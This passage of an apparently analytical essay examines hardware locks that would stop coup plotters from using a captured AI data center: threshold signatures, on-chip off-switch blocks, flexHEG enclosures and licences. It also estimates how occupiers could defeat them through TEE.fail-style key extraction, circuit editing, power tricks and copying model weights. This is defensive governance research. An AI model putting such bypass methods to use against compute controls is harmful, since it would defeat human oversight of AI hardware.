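The soldiers can run the job that the court officer refused, but they would have to lie to claim that the court approved it. Wu and colleagues treat control over the official record of an action as a separate power from control over the action itself, and soldiers who hold the server have both. They can delete the refusal from the log or enter a false approval. Signed votes help because outsiders can check whether a supposed approval is real. The court officer should also keep a copy of the refusal somewhere else.

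A refusal can also help outsiders detect that someone has bypassed the scheme. If the allied government refuses a job on Monday, gets no further requests, and hears on Thursday that the site is still drawing its usual 100 megawatts, it has good reason to suspect a bypass. Customers can then move their data and suppliers can stop deliveries, perhaps before anyone abroad has worked out who is in charge of the country.

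A refusal's legal effect is probably weaker. An officer or manager who runs a computing job after a keyholder's recorded refusal will find it hard to argue that the job looked authorised, though an engineer forced at gunpoint may still have a defence. But legal risk deters only people who expect the courts to outlast the occupier, and the prospect of a trial can also give plotters a reason to hold on to power.

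A public refusal from the defence ministry may matter most to soldiers who haven't chosen a side. In Singh's theory, officers in a coup try to guess what other officers will do, so the refusal is evidence that the plotters haven't won yet.

One objection to the test is that coups may depend mostly on what people believe. If so, a keyholder who can't stop a single chip but can embarrass the plotters on the first morning may matter more than one who can stop every chip a month later. History gives this objection some support. Nearly half of the attempted coups in the Cline Center's registry failed, and locks on AI compute played no part. The totals don't show why each attempt failed, but refusals by officers and officials plausibly contributed.

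The objection is largely right about the first few days, but it is a weaker case against keyholder schemes than it seems. A judge or minister can denounce a coup on the radio without a vote on data center jobs, and an undecided captain is likely to care much more about what the generals are doing than about who approved a computing job. Rabinowitz's doubt about Singh also applies here, since a refusal may persuade soldiers only when they already distrust the plotters. The foreign keyholders can speak most freely, but they may have the least influence on soldiers, and plotters could use a foreign refusal as propaganda. If the plotters cut communications, as the RSF did in Khartoum, some people will not hear the refusal.

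Later, most of the undecided soldiers will have picked a side. A keyholder's refusal then has to sway the civil servants and engineers whose cooperation the new rulers still need, and Davidson and colleagues expect AI to replace these people eventually. A vote will therefore probably lose political value over the same months in which captured compute becomes more useful.

A scheme can combine the two kinds of refusal. A cryptographic keyholder can refuse as publicly as a voter, with the same effect on soldiers, courts and foreign governments, and the chips will also stop eventually. But the keyholder is in more danger, because soldiers have much more reason to look for someone whose key share they need than for someone whose vote they can ignore.

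## How can hardware make a keyholder's consent necessary?

The court officer's refusal can stop the phone-records job only if the accelerators need something that nobody in the occupied building can make, such as a digital signature. Several designs use signatures this way, and they differ mainly in where the signature is checked and who can change the check.

### Checking a signature without being able to make one

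A signature scheme starts from a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to undo. For example, suppose all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23. The signer picks a secret key, say 7, and computes 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. The signer can publish 13 as the public key. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret key by trying every power of 2 until one gave 13. Real schemes use numbers with more than 70 digits, and nobody knows how to get from the public key back to the secret key on an ordinary computer in any useful time.

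To sign a licence, the signer takes a fresh random number, say 3, and computes 2³ = 8. A public formula called a hash function scrambles the licence text and the 8 into another number, say 4. The signer then computes 3 + 4 × 7 = 31, divides by 11 and keeps the remainder, 9. The divisor is 11 because the powers of 2 in this arithmetic repeat every 11 steps. The signature is the pair 8 and 9.

The chip has the licence, the signature and the public key, 13. It computes the 4 itself with the hash function, then checks that 2⁹ and 8 × 13⁴ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 6, because 13 is 2⁷ in this arithmetic, so both equal 2 raised to the power 3 + 4 × 7. The chip can check this without knowing the 7, which is the private key. If someone changes a word of the licence, the hash function gives a different number and, at realistic sizes, the two results no longer match.

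Each chip stores only public keys, which anyone may know. Soldiers who seize all 100,000 accelerators get only copies of the same 13 public keys.

### Five people, one signature

A k-of-n rule requires splitting the key, 7, so that no single keyholder has it. For a two-of-three rule, the key can be the height at position 0 of a straight line that rises by 3 with each step. The line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16, which leave remainders of 10, 2 and 5 when divided by 11. Each keyholder gets one of these remainders as a key share. Two points determine a straight line, so any two keyholders could work out the height at position 0. One point is compatible with every possible height there, so a single share reveals nothing about the key.

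The keyholders can also sign without ever reconstructing the key, 7. Suppose keyholders 1 and 3 want to sign the licence above. They pick the random numbers 1 and 2, which add up to the 3 in the earlier example. Each multiplies their share by a weight that depends only on who is signing: 7 for keyholder 1 and 5 for keyholder 3. Keyholder 1 computes 1 + 4 × 7 × 10 = 281, which leaves 6 after division by 11. Keyholder 3 computes 2 + 4 × 5 × 5 = 102, which leaves 3. These add up to 9, the same result the single signer produced. Real protocols add steps to catch a keyholder who cheats. A five-of-seven rule replaces the straight line with a curve that takes five points to determine, so an occupier who captures four shares learns nothing about the key.

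When five of the seven keyholders sign with shares of one private key, they produce a single ordinary signature, so the chip needs no extra circuitry to require five people's consent. A designer could instead store seven public keys on the chip and have it count valid signatures, which shows who approved but fixes the list of keyholders. With shares, five keyholders can issue a new set for the same public key when somebody dies or resigns. Old shares keep working until their holders destroy them, so a former keyholder who later joins a coup could still help sign with one.

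Two mistakes would defeat this arrangement even before soldiers arrived. The first is to have one person generate the key and deal out the shares, because that person would know the key and could sign alone forever. The keyholders should instead run a protocol that creates the shares without anyone ever holding the whole key. The second mistake is to keep a backup of the complete key in one safe. The keyholders do need backups, because the chips would never run again if every copy were lost, but they should back up their shares separately.

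### An off-switch in ten thousand pieces

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a circuit that would do the checking. The design scatters thousands of small, independent security blocks across each accelerator, and each block controls a simple but essential part of the chip's work. One block might decide, for example, whether a packet of data goes left or right. A block works like this:

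1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero. The block generates a random 128-bit number.
2. The chip collects the numbers from all its blocks and sends them out, probably through the chip's owner.
3. Whoever authorises the chip signs a licence for each number. At the invented site, this takes five of the seven key shares.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit.
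5. If the signature is valid, the allowance rises by the amount in the licence.
6. Every operation the block lets through lowers the allowance by one.
7. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip's work, and the chip's results become useless.

The random number prevents an occupier from reusing old licences, because each one is valid only for a number that no block is likely to generate again. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each were licensed twice a day for five years, there would be about 36 trillion past licences, and the chance that a new number matched any of them would be about 1 in 10²⁵. A power interruption also resets every block's remaining allowance to zero. Soldiers who shut down the generators, as the RSF did in Khartoum, would need five signatures to start computing again.

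The blocks take up little of the chip. Most of each block is the signature checker, which has about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks have 400 million transistors, which is 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Their share of the chip's area is the same only if their transistors are packed as densely as the rest.

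Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget once engineers add circuits to hide the chip's power use and timing from an eavesdropper and to detect deliberate voltage disturbances. I think the eavesdropping concern mostly doesn't apply to the main block, which contains no secret.

 

Even blocks five times the size would add only 2.5 percent.

The design also mixes in other kinds of block, in case a quantum computer breaks the signature scheme. Some share a secret key with the authoriser. Others hold 10,000 secret bits, and each licence has to reveal the right 50 of them. These blocks do contain secrets, so someone outside the building has to keep the matching list. The chip works only if all its blocks do, so whoever keeps the list gains an extra veto but can't run the site without the five signatures.

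At this scale, computers have to sign for the keyholders. Each time the invented site asks for licences, its 100,000 accelerators, with 10,000 blocks each, send out a billion random numbers, or 16 gigabytes. Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes per chip is closer to what 1,000 blocks would send, since 10,000 would send 160 kilobytes. At two licences a day per block, the keyholders' computers would sign about 23,000 licences a second. The keyholders could instead sign one summary of all the numbers, but then every block would need extra circuitry to check that the summary covers its own number. With either method, the court officer doesn't read the requests. A computer in the officer's care signs them under a standing instruction, and the officer can refuse only by switching it off. Anyone who takes over that computer has the officer's share.

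Petrie leaves open who should authorise the chips, but suggests domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement. The paper recommends requiring signatures from several independent parties, mainly so that a thief would need more than one key. Three officials in the same ministry might meet that requirement but would offer little protection in a coup.

### Why silence should mean no

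A simpler lock would let the chips run until someone sends a signed "off" message, but whoever has the chip controls what information reaches it and can block the message (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*). An occupier could pull the site's outside cable and the accelerators would go on working over the internal network. If the chips need regular licences, pulling the cable hurts only the occupier, who then has to get a billion numbers out and a billion signatures back in some other way.

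Regular approval also helps a keyholder who is in prison, in hiding or cut off from the internet. That person could not send an off signal, but under a licence system their silence counts as a refusal. Permissive action links, the nuclear precedent that Sastry and colleagues cite, also default to refusal, since the weapon stays locked until someone enters a code. An off signal is faster, though. If it gets through before the soldiers cut the network connection, the chips stop at once, while licences let the occupier use whatever allowance remains.

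In the best-known case of a remote lock on looted equipment, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, in southern Ukraine, in 2022. Fylyppov and Lister, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, report for CNN that the thieves hauled some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya but could not turn on the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. This account depends on one unnamed contact. The German broadcaster DW mostly repeats it, but adds that the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad said in comments on the dealer's Facebook posts about the thefts that a remote lock was stopping its machines from working. That makes the claim of remote locking fairly credible.

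The harvesters stolen from Melitopol seem to have been locked by an off signal. They could be tracked by GPS as far as a Chechen village, so the thieves evidently had not cut their connection. If the thieves had removed the right antenna early enough, the harvesters might have started, though neither report explains how the lock worked. The dealer didn't get the machines back. CNN's contact said that the thieves seemed to have found consultants who were trying to bypass the lock, and that the thieves could sell the harvesters for spare parts.

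Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) cites anonymous sources who say that the Dutch company ASML and its customer TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, have ways to disable the world's most advanced chipmaking machines if China invades. The Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready* carries the same story, so it doesn't independently confirm the claim, but it also reports that ASML reassured the Dutch government after officials asked about the threat. Nobody has tested the ability against an army, at least in public.

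An invasion across a strait would probably give ASML some warning, and its headquarters in the Netherlands would be out of the invader's reach. Coup plotters try to give no warning, and they may be in the data center before anyone abroad knows there is something to switch off. In both Melitopol and Taiwan, a company could apparently act without asking several independent parties. That makes a quick response easier, but a government that had the company within reach could prevent it by pressuring that one firm.

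### Licences for chips that already exist

RAND, a US research organisation, proposed a version called offline licensing in 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides it into a licence, a meter that measures how much the chip has done, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. The meter could count arithmetic operations, energy, data moved to memory or a combination. Selling access to a chip's features is already an established business, and Intel has required customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of its processors under the name Intel On Demand.

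In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, a chip without a licence falls back to 1 percent of its performance. That is negligible for export controls, but at the hypothetical site it is equal to a thousand accelerators at full performance. An occupier could not train a large model with that, but it might be enough to match phone records against a list of names. A scheme designed with coups in mind should probably stop the chips altogether, even though this would make every administrative mistake more disruptive.

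*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how to add offline licensing to chips by updating their firmware. Each licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number and a number of clock cycles. Before it accepts a licence, the chip checks that the identity number is its own, that the serial number is higher than any it has used, and that the signature is valid. It then records the serial number, adds the cycles to its allowance and starts work. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, enough for a little under a week on a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

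The record of used serial numbers must survive a restart and be impossible to reset. Petrie suggests storing it in tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, though a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and a five-year life, a chip could accept a new licence only every 18 days on average, so each licence would have to cover about 18 days of use. Infrequent renewals are convenient for the owner in peacetime, but an occupier who arrived the day after a renewal could use the chips for most of that period without a new licence.

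The more serious weakness of a keyholder scheme is that the keyholders' public key is stored in the firmware. The chip accepts any newer firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so the manufacturer can issue a version with a different public key or no lock at all. Petrie suggests that several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, should sign each licence, but this rule does not protect against whoever has the firmware signing key. At the invented site, the chip designer abroad has one vote in seven but could authorise the whole site alone. By the test that Wu and colleagues use, the designer has execution authority, and the other six have it only as long as the designer does not change the firmware.

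The embedded off-switch avoids this problem because its public key is part of the circuit, where no update can change it. This also means nobody can repair a mistake in it.

### A guarded processor beside the chip

The flexHEG design, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, moves the check into a separate processor. Petrie and colleagues would put each accelerator and all its memory into a tamper-proof enclosure with a small guarantee processor, ideally one with a published design that any government can inspect. The guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out and block the accelerator when a job breaks a rule or a licence has expired. If the enclosure's sensors detect a break-in, a separate circuit wipes the secrets on both chips and can also blow fuses that permanently disable the accelerator.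 Nobody can trigger that circuit remotely, so a keyholder abroad could not use it as an off switch.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie explain how governments might share control of the rules. Major states or blocs would be "approvers", and the manufacturer would load their public keys into the guarantee processor when it assembles the device. Changing the rules would require every approver's signature, so the manufacturer could no longer change the lock alone, as it could in the firmware design. Each version of the rules would expire after, for example, three months by the device's own clock, and the device would then lock down unless it had received a new version. If the approvers could not agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones, so that no single government could lock everyone's chips by withholding its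 signature.

This expiry date is poorly suited to disabling a single occupied data center. The rules are normally the same for everyone, so governments that let them lapse would also shut down their own accelerators. An operating licence is better suited because it can name particular devices. Petrie and colleagues suggest that licences could require the signatures of all or a majority of a set of governments. If seven governments must approve by majority and a coup succeeds in one of them, the new rulers have one signature and need three from abroad. No single government can block a licence, which protects the site from one hostile neighbour in normal times.

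FlexHEG devices could also fall back to a limited set of permitted work when their licence or rules expire. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights, since it would guarantee everyone some computation that no government could take away. But that guarantee would also cover an occupier, much as RAND's 1 percent does.

How much the guarantee processor can block also depends on where it sits. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour a design in which all data must pass through it. They think engineers could build this fairly quickly by replacing the network interface controller, which connects a server's accelerators to the wider data center, perhaps without the accelerator manufacturer's help. This would work well against a training run on thousands of accelerators. But the 72 accelerators in a modern rack can exchange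 data over a separate fast network, so a job that fits in one rack, such as running a large model, might avoid the check.

### Keys to the model weights

Keyholders could control who can read the model weights, which would protect against thieves who copy them. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key, then encrypts that key with the keyholders' public key. Loading the model requires five of the seven keyholders to apply their shares of the private key. Each produces a partial result, and the five results together recover the random key. As with signing, no keyholder has to reveal their share.

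The recovered key should go straight into the accelerator, because an administrator who sees it can copy it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a FlexHEG device could encrypt weights before they leave it, so that only particular other devices could decrypt them. In their sketch, the devices hold the decryption keys. A scheme with keyholders would also require five people to approve before a given device receives its key. All the accelerator's memory is inside the enclosure, so even the site's own staff could run the model but not extract it.

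Keyholders can withdraw a licence more easily than their consent to decryption. Once the decrypted weights are in an accelerator's memory, refusing to decrypt them has no effect until someone restarts the machine. Soldiers who arrive while the model is running can keep using it as long as the power stays on and the licences last. An occupier who brings another model, such as one whose weights anyone can download, doesn't need the keyholders to decrypt anything.

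A designer could make the guarantee processor erase the weights whenever a licence lapses. The occupier would then need five approvals for a new licence and another five to decrypt the weights again.

### How ready the designs are

Ansari's feasibility classes include "near-term" for work that requires engineering but no basic research, "requires R&D" for ideas that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype, and "speculative" for ideas with no clear path to being built.

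| Design | Ansari's rating | Time estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licences that use security features of existing chips | Near-term against ordinary attackers, requires R&D against a state | Petrie (2024): a proof of concept in 3 months, a sturdier version in 6, deployment within a year |
| Off-switch blocks inside the chip | Requires R&D | 18 months to 4 years of development for on-chip mechanisms, then about 4 years to spread |
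| FlexHEG built into new accelerators | Requires R&D | Petrie and Aarne: 3.7 to 7.9 years until older chips no longer matter at the frontier |
| Approval by several parties | Speculative | None |

The firmware estimate is the most optimistic, and it now looks unrealistic. Petrie wrote in 2024 that the H100 appeared to have the necessary security features already, but two years later Ansari still classed hardware-enforced licensing as needing research. A chip designer also has to want to support licensing, because the firmware needs the manufacturer's signature, and few customers will ask for a chip that stops working without a license.

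Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for flexHEG design changes, plus the 2.7 to 3.9 years that a new generation of accelerators takes to make the old one obsolete for frontier development. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, flexHEG accelerators would make older ones obsolete for that purpose between the middle of 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which is why they also consider retrofits. Protection against coups may come even later than 2034, because an occupier doesn't need frontier hardware and could still do a great deal of surveillance with a site full of five-year-old accelerators without locks.

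Some of the parts exist. IBM sells security devices in enclosures that wipe their keys when someone breaks in, but an AI accelerator gives off much more heat than those enclosures were built to handle. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of an accelerator's power use, but locking a chip would take much more than measuring it. Joint signing is the most mature part, because it is mostly software and the chip receives an ordinary signature.

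Keyholders can sign a weekly licence days before the old allowance runs out, so a slow signature doesn't hold anything up, which would ease Ansari's concern about delays. But weekly licences don't settle what should happen when a keyholder fails to respond. If the others can proceed without the missing signature, they can also proceed when soldiers have stopped that keyholder from signing.

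## How long would a hardware lock hold?

Suppose the accelerators at the invented site check licences, soldiers hold the building, and three keyholders refuse to sign anything more. The chips keep running until they use up the allowances the keyholders have already signed, which cannot be revoked. They then stay idle unless the occupier's engineers defeat the lock. We therefore need to estimate both how long the existing allowances last and how long the engineers would need to make the chips run without the keyholders' consent.

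### Consent the keyholders cannot take back

If a licence covers one day of work at full speed and the soldiers arrive an hour after the chips accepted a new one, each accelerator has 23 hours left. Across the hypothetical site's 100,000 accelerators, that comes to 2.3 million accelerator-hours. This is about five-sixths of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which Petrie and Aarne describe as taking 2,048 accelerators 56 days, or about 2.75 million accelerator-hours.

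An occupier probably couldn't train a large model in those 23 hours, because training takes long preparation and a willing staff. Running a finished model or doing the phone-records job takes much less.

The occupier also doesn't have to use the allowance in one day, because Petrie's embedded off-switch limits the amount of computation, not the time it takes. Accelerators running at a tenth of full speed would take 230 hours, or about 9.6 days, to use it up. The occupier could also run 10,000 accelerators at full speed while the other 90,000 sat idle with the power on, then move to the next 10,000. Neither method produces extra computation, but 9.6 days is longer than the seven days that plotters must hold power for their coup to count as a success.

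The length of the licence changes these figures a great deal:

| Licence covers | Soldiers arrive | Accelerator-hours left | Lasts at full speed | Lasts at a tenth of full speed | Accelerators that could run nonstop for a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hour | Just after renewal | 100,000 | 1 hour | 10 hours | About 600 |
| One day | An hour after renewal | 2.3 million | 23 hours | 9.6 days | About 13,700 |
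| One week | An hour after renewal | 16.7 million | 167 hours | 70 days | About 99,400 |

With weekly licences, an occupier could use almost the whole site for a week. With hourly licences, it could keep only about 600 accelerators' worth of work running steadily, though that might be plenty to process the phone records.

A designer should assume that the occupier gets nearly a full licence, because plotters can choose when to seize the site and anyone who works there could tell them when the chips renew. Soldiers who arrived at a random time would find, on average, about half of the allowance left.

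### Two gaps to close

The easiest way to stop an occupier from stretching a licence by running the chip slowly is to give the licence an expiry time as well as a work limit. In Chandra and colleagues' scheme, a licence has a budget and a time window, and the device halts when either runs out. A 23-hour licence then ends within 23 hours, however slowly the chip runs. For this to work, the chip needs a clock that the occupier can't turn back. Petrie and Aarne include accurate timekeeping among the requirements for flexHEG, but Petrie's off-switch blocks only count operations, so someone would have to add a trustworthy clock to that design.

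The other gap is that licences can accumulate. Each valid licence in Petrie's design adds to the block's remaining allowance, and the paper sets no upper limit. An owner who wanted to avoid renewals over a holiday could request thirty daily licences in a row, and the keyholders' computers, which sign under standing instructions, might approve them all. The chips would then have 72 million accelerator-hours, enough to run the site at full speed for a month or at a tenth of full speed for 300 days.

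Chandra and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, in which the accelerator enforces a maximum that no licence can exceed, whatever the issuers decide. For this purpose, the limit has to apply to the total across licences, because thirty small licences add up to a large one. The chip would then reject any licence that raised its allowance above, say, one day's work.

Even that limit would not fully protect the firmware version. The off-switch's random numbers prevent anyone from preparing licences in advance, but the firmware version uses rising serial numbers, so keyholders could sign a month of licences for the operator to keep on a disk. Soldiers who found the disk could load a new licence whenever the last ran out, without triggering the chip's limit. To prevent this, the keyholders would have to refuse to sign licences in advance or give every licence an expiry time.

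These are all reasons to keep licences short, but Petrie suggests making each one last for days, so that a site has time to restore a broken connection to its keyholders.

### What a power cut does

A restart wipes the off-switch's allowance, so anyone who can cut the site's electricity can stop the chips before the allowance runs out. They only have to keep the power off until the backup batteries are drained and prevent the generators from taking over. When the power returns, the chips need new licences, which the keyholders can withhold.

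One loyal technician who reaches the main breaker can cancel everything the keyholders signed, even without a vote or a key share. None of the seven keyholders can do this. The soldiers can punish the technician, but they can't make anyone in the building undo the cancellation.

Running slowly also leaves the site more exposed to power cuts, because all 100,000 accelerators have to stay on for the full 9.6 days. Hardware faults would matter much less. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 accelerators. At the same rate, the invented site would have about 54 interruptions a day. If each one forced a server with eight accelerators to restart, about 4 percent of the site would lose its allowance over 9.6 days.

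A site that generates its own power is much harder to stop. Diesel generators burn roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so at 100 megawatts the invented site would need about 600,000 litres a day, or around 17 large tanker lorries. Soldiers who hold the roads might be able to deliver that much for a day, but probably not for long. A site with its own gas-fired power station would not need the lorries, so stopping it would require someone to shut off the gas.

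Outsiders can use this weakness only while the electricity company is still free to refuse the plotters, and only if somebody there knows that a brief power cut is enough. If the plotters already control the grid, they will protect the supply.

### Protected modes that failed for under $1,000

Nobody has built the lock, so the closest evidence about how long it would withstand an attack comes from the trusted execution environment, a security feature that server processors already have. It lets a customer run a program on someone else's machine in a protected mode, where the machine's owner should be unable to read or change the program. The processor also produces a signed report that the customer can check to confirm that the program is running in this mode.

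*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes an attack that defeated the protected modes of current Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such an attack at about $170,000. On Intel machines, the researchers obtained secret keys that let them sign false reports, so they could run programs without protection and still pass the customer's check. This also worked for jobs that were supposed to be running in the protected mode of NVIDIA accelerators.

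The manufacturers did not dispute the result. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD announced no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025), for the same reason. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that an attacker with physical access is "exactly the threat model" that these features should withstand.

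The manufacturers' position is reasonable when the data center's operator guards the machines, because the feature then only has to stop hackers and other customers. The feature does not help when the operator is the attacker. An occupier takes over the operator's role, so Schneier is right here.

Some users of protected modes have responded by accepting reports only from machines in places they consider physically secure. That will keep out a hobbyist with a server at home, but it would not stop an occupier, because the captured machines would still be on the approved list.

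The result applies most directly to licences that rely on existing chips' security features. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable states, note that some of the protections on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on the protected mode of the processor beside them. They add that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. A firmware lock would probably slow soldiers without engineers, but nobody has shown that it would hold for more than a few weeks against a skilled team with the chips in a lab.

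### A billion small locks

The off-switch design differs from these protected modes in two important ways. Chuang and colleagues succeeded by obtaining secret keys, and Petrie's main type of block has none. They could also use what they took from one machine to vouch for others, whereas disabling one off-switch block disables only that block, and the hypothetical site has a billion of them.

Petrie says in one place that an attacker must get past every block on a chip, and in another that disabling most of them would be enough. Suppose that just over half is enough, and that a machine could disable one block a second without damaging the circuits around it. An accelerator with 10,000 blocks would take about 83 minutes. A workshop with 100 of these machines would unlock a thousand accelerators in 14 hours and the whole site in 58 days.

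If each block took a minute instead, the first thousand accelerators would take 35 days and the whole site nine and a half years. The time per block, which nobody knows, is therefore the most important number in the design. Petrie gives two reasons to expect it to be long. The circuits on modern accelerators are finer than most circuit-editing tools can resolve, and a designer can place the security circuits so close to the essential ones that a slip ruins the chip.

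Petrie estimates an attack time for only one kind of block, the backup type, which holds 10,000 secret bits and requires each licence to reveal the right 50. An attacker who had recorded every monthly licence for five years would know about half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50. That would take about 34 million guesses, or about a year at one second per guess. The attacker would then have one licence and would still have to defeat the other kinds of block. Having many blocks does not protect against guessing, however, because every block on every chip could test guesses at the same time.

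The most worrying possibility is a design mistake, which every copy of a block would share. An occupier who found it could perhaps unlock the whole site at once. Petrie's defence against this is a mix of block types.

None of this has met a real attacker, and newer engineering work has not filled the gap. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, designed circuits that slow an accelerator by restricting its memory system, and some of them cut performance by up to 80 percent. They tested the circuits in a simulator, and their threat model allows a human attacker to have physical access but assumes that the attacker can't alter the chip. An occupier would try to do exactly that. (An 80 percent cut would also leave the invented site with the equivalent of 20,000 accelerators, so a throttle alone would be a weak lock.)

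### Which attackers the designs expect

Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project with about a billion dollars and real hardware expertise, but no state backing, from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. The more ambitious goal is to resist a state that has the chips and attacks them openly. An occupier who unlocked a few hundred accelerators would not have defeated the design by Petrie's standard.

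Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers:

- Companies that want to avoid fees or rules. They mostly look for weaknesses in software and firmware, and Ansari thinks that existing techniques can handle them in principle.
- Well-funded groups outside government. They can attack some chips physically, but not on an industrial scale.
- States with specialised laboratories for taking chips apart. They could probably defeat individual chips, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands. The greater danger is that a state plants a weakness while the chips are being designed or made.

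An occupier doesn't fit neatly into any of these tiers. On the first day it may have less hardware skill than a company trying to avoid fees, but it has 100,000 chips and no inspectors to fear. If the coup succeeds, the new rulers inherit the state's laboratories, which in a few countries would put them in the top tier. Most countries have no laboratories that capable, so their new rulers would need help from a foreign government.

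Ansari concludes that a lock should make cheating cost more than compliance for companies and private groups, and ensure that a state's tampering leaves evidence for inspectors, but doesn't have to be unbreakable. This is sensible for a treaty, where a state wants to look compliant, but it does little against an occupier who is already in open revolt and doesn't mind leaving evidence. Petrie and Aarne draw the same distinction between covert and overt attackers, and think an overt attacker calls for hardware that disables itself.

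They also describe how an overt state might put thousands of experts to work on finding a flaw, then apply the method across all its accelerators. Finding the flaw might take months, but applying it might take only hours. Work on the attack can also begin long before the allowance starts to run down. A defence ministry that planned to support a coup, or a foreign government that wanted to help one, could buy the same model of accelerator years earlier and study it in private, so the soldiers might arrive with a working method.

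### Hardware that destroys itself

Petrie and Aarne describe several ways a tamper-responding enclosure, like the one in flexHEG, could permanently disable an accelerator. Capacitors inside the enclosure could release a surge that burns out the accelerator, or a high voltage could irreversibly change thousands of tiny connections that the chip needs to work. A third idea, which they call more experimental, is to ignite a small amount of reactive material on the chip. A battery would keep the sensors running when outside power is off.

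In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, with the top rating under the US government standard for tamper-resistant hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers broke an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they can't estimate the cost per device.

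An enclosure for an AI accelerator also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat without letting tools in. Air cooling needs holes, and liquid cooling needs pipes through the wall. Larger enclosures are easier to build, since an engineer can enclose a whole rack without redesigning the accelerators, but one break-in gives access to every chip inside. With 72 accelerators per enclosure, an occupier of the invented site would have to open about 1,400 enclosures instead of 100,000. Nobody could open them for ordinary repairs, so each would need spare accelerators for those that fail.

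Self-destruction also deters an occupier less than it deters a company. A company that tries to cheat risks losing expensive hardware it could have kept using legally. An occupier's accelerators are useless anyway once the allowance runs out, so its engineers can ruin a thousand of them, only 1 percent of the site, while learning to bypass the lock.

### Data centers built to resist states

Two recent projects would protect the whole building. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants AI companies to be able to secure themselves against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to a billion dollars. Their draft requires tamper protection for the parts of an accelerator where data is unencrypted, and two authorised people present at all times in the most sensitive areas. It also limits how fast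 data can leave the zone that holds the model weights.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for running trained models. They would use strict internal partitions, one-way data links, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. According to RAND, operators could build them today with proven technology, but limited connections, fixed software and restricted access would make them unsuitable for most customers. RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response.

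Both designs mainly aim to keep the weights secret and the system unaltered. RAND also names misuse as a risk, but the protections it lists would do little to stop an occupier who left the system alone and queried the model as its owners did. Guards enforce the rules requiring two authorised people, and after an armed seizure the guards work for the occupier. A site that serves emergency responders might also be an especially attractive target for plotters. These designs could still help a good deal if combined with licences, because an occupier would then have to defeat a hardened machine to get past the lock.

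### Chips without locks, and copied weights

An occupier that also has unlocked chips may not need to defeat the lock. Owners buy accelerators in stages, so a real site could hold both locked and unlocked generations. If a fifth of the invented site's accelerators had no lock, they would deliver about 3.4 million accelerator-hours every week, more than all 100,000 would deliver on a one-day licence. New rulers would also control the rest of the country's data centers, including older ones that predate any lock. This gap will last at least until locked accelerators have replaced the older ones.

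Buying or renting chips abroad is another way around a lock. Petrie and Aarne think that Chinese AI companies probably use smuggled accelerators and foreign cloud services to get past American export controls. Cloud companies can close the accounts of customers they identify, but Ansari points out that a customer can split a job among several providers so that none of them sees its full size. The chips don't all have to be in one place either, since developers have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. Models of that size are small by current standards, but the same methods might still be enough for a government that wants to adapt a model for its own purposes.

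Other hardware becomes much more useful if the occupier can also take the weights. The weights are harder to protect than the chips' computing time, because the occupier only has to succeed once. Petrie and Aarne note that getting past licences might mean modifying thousands of devices, while stealing data might take only one. The paper on *CloakLM* (2026), a system for hiding weights in accelerator memory, explains that even NVIDIA's protected mode controls which programs may read the memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, because encrypting them would slow every access too much.

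Copying a terabyte of weights at a gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes, and licences don't slow it. Thiergart and colleagues propose limiting outgoing data, which would help against thieves on the network. At one megabit a second, for example, copying the same terabyte would take about three months. But an occupier could carry the drives out of the building, so the protection would depend on encryption whose keys the soldiers can't reach.

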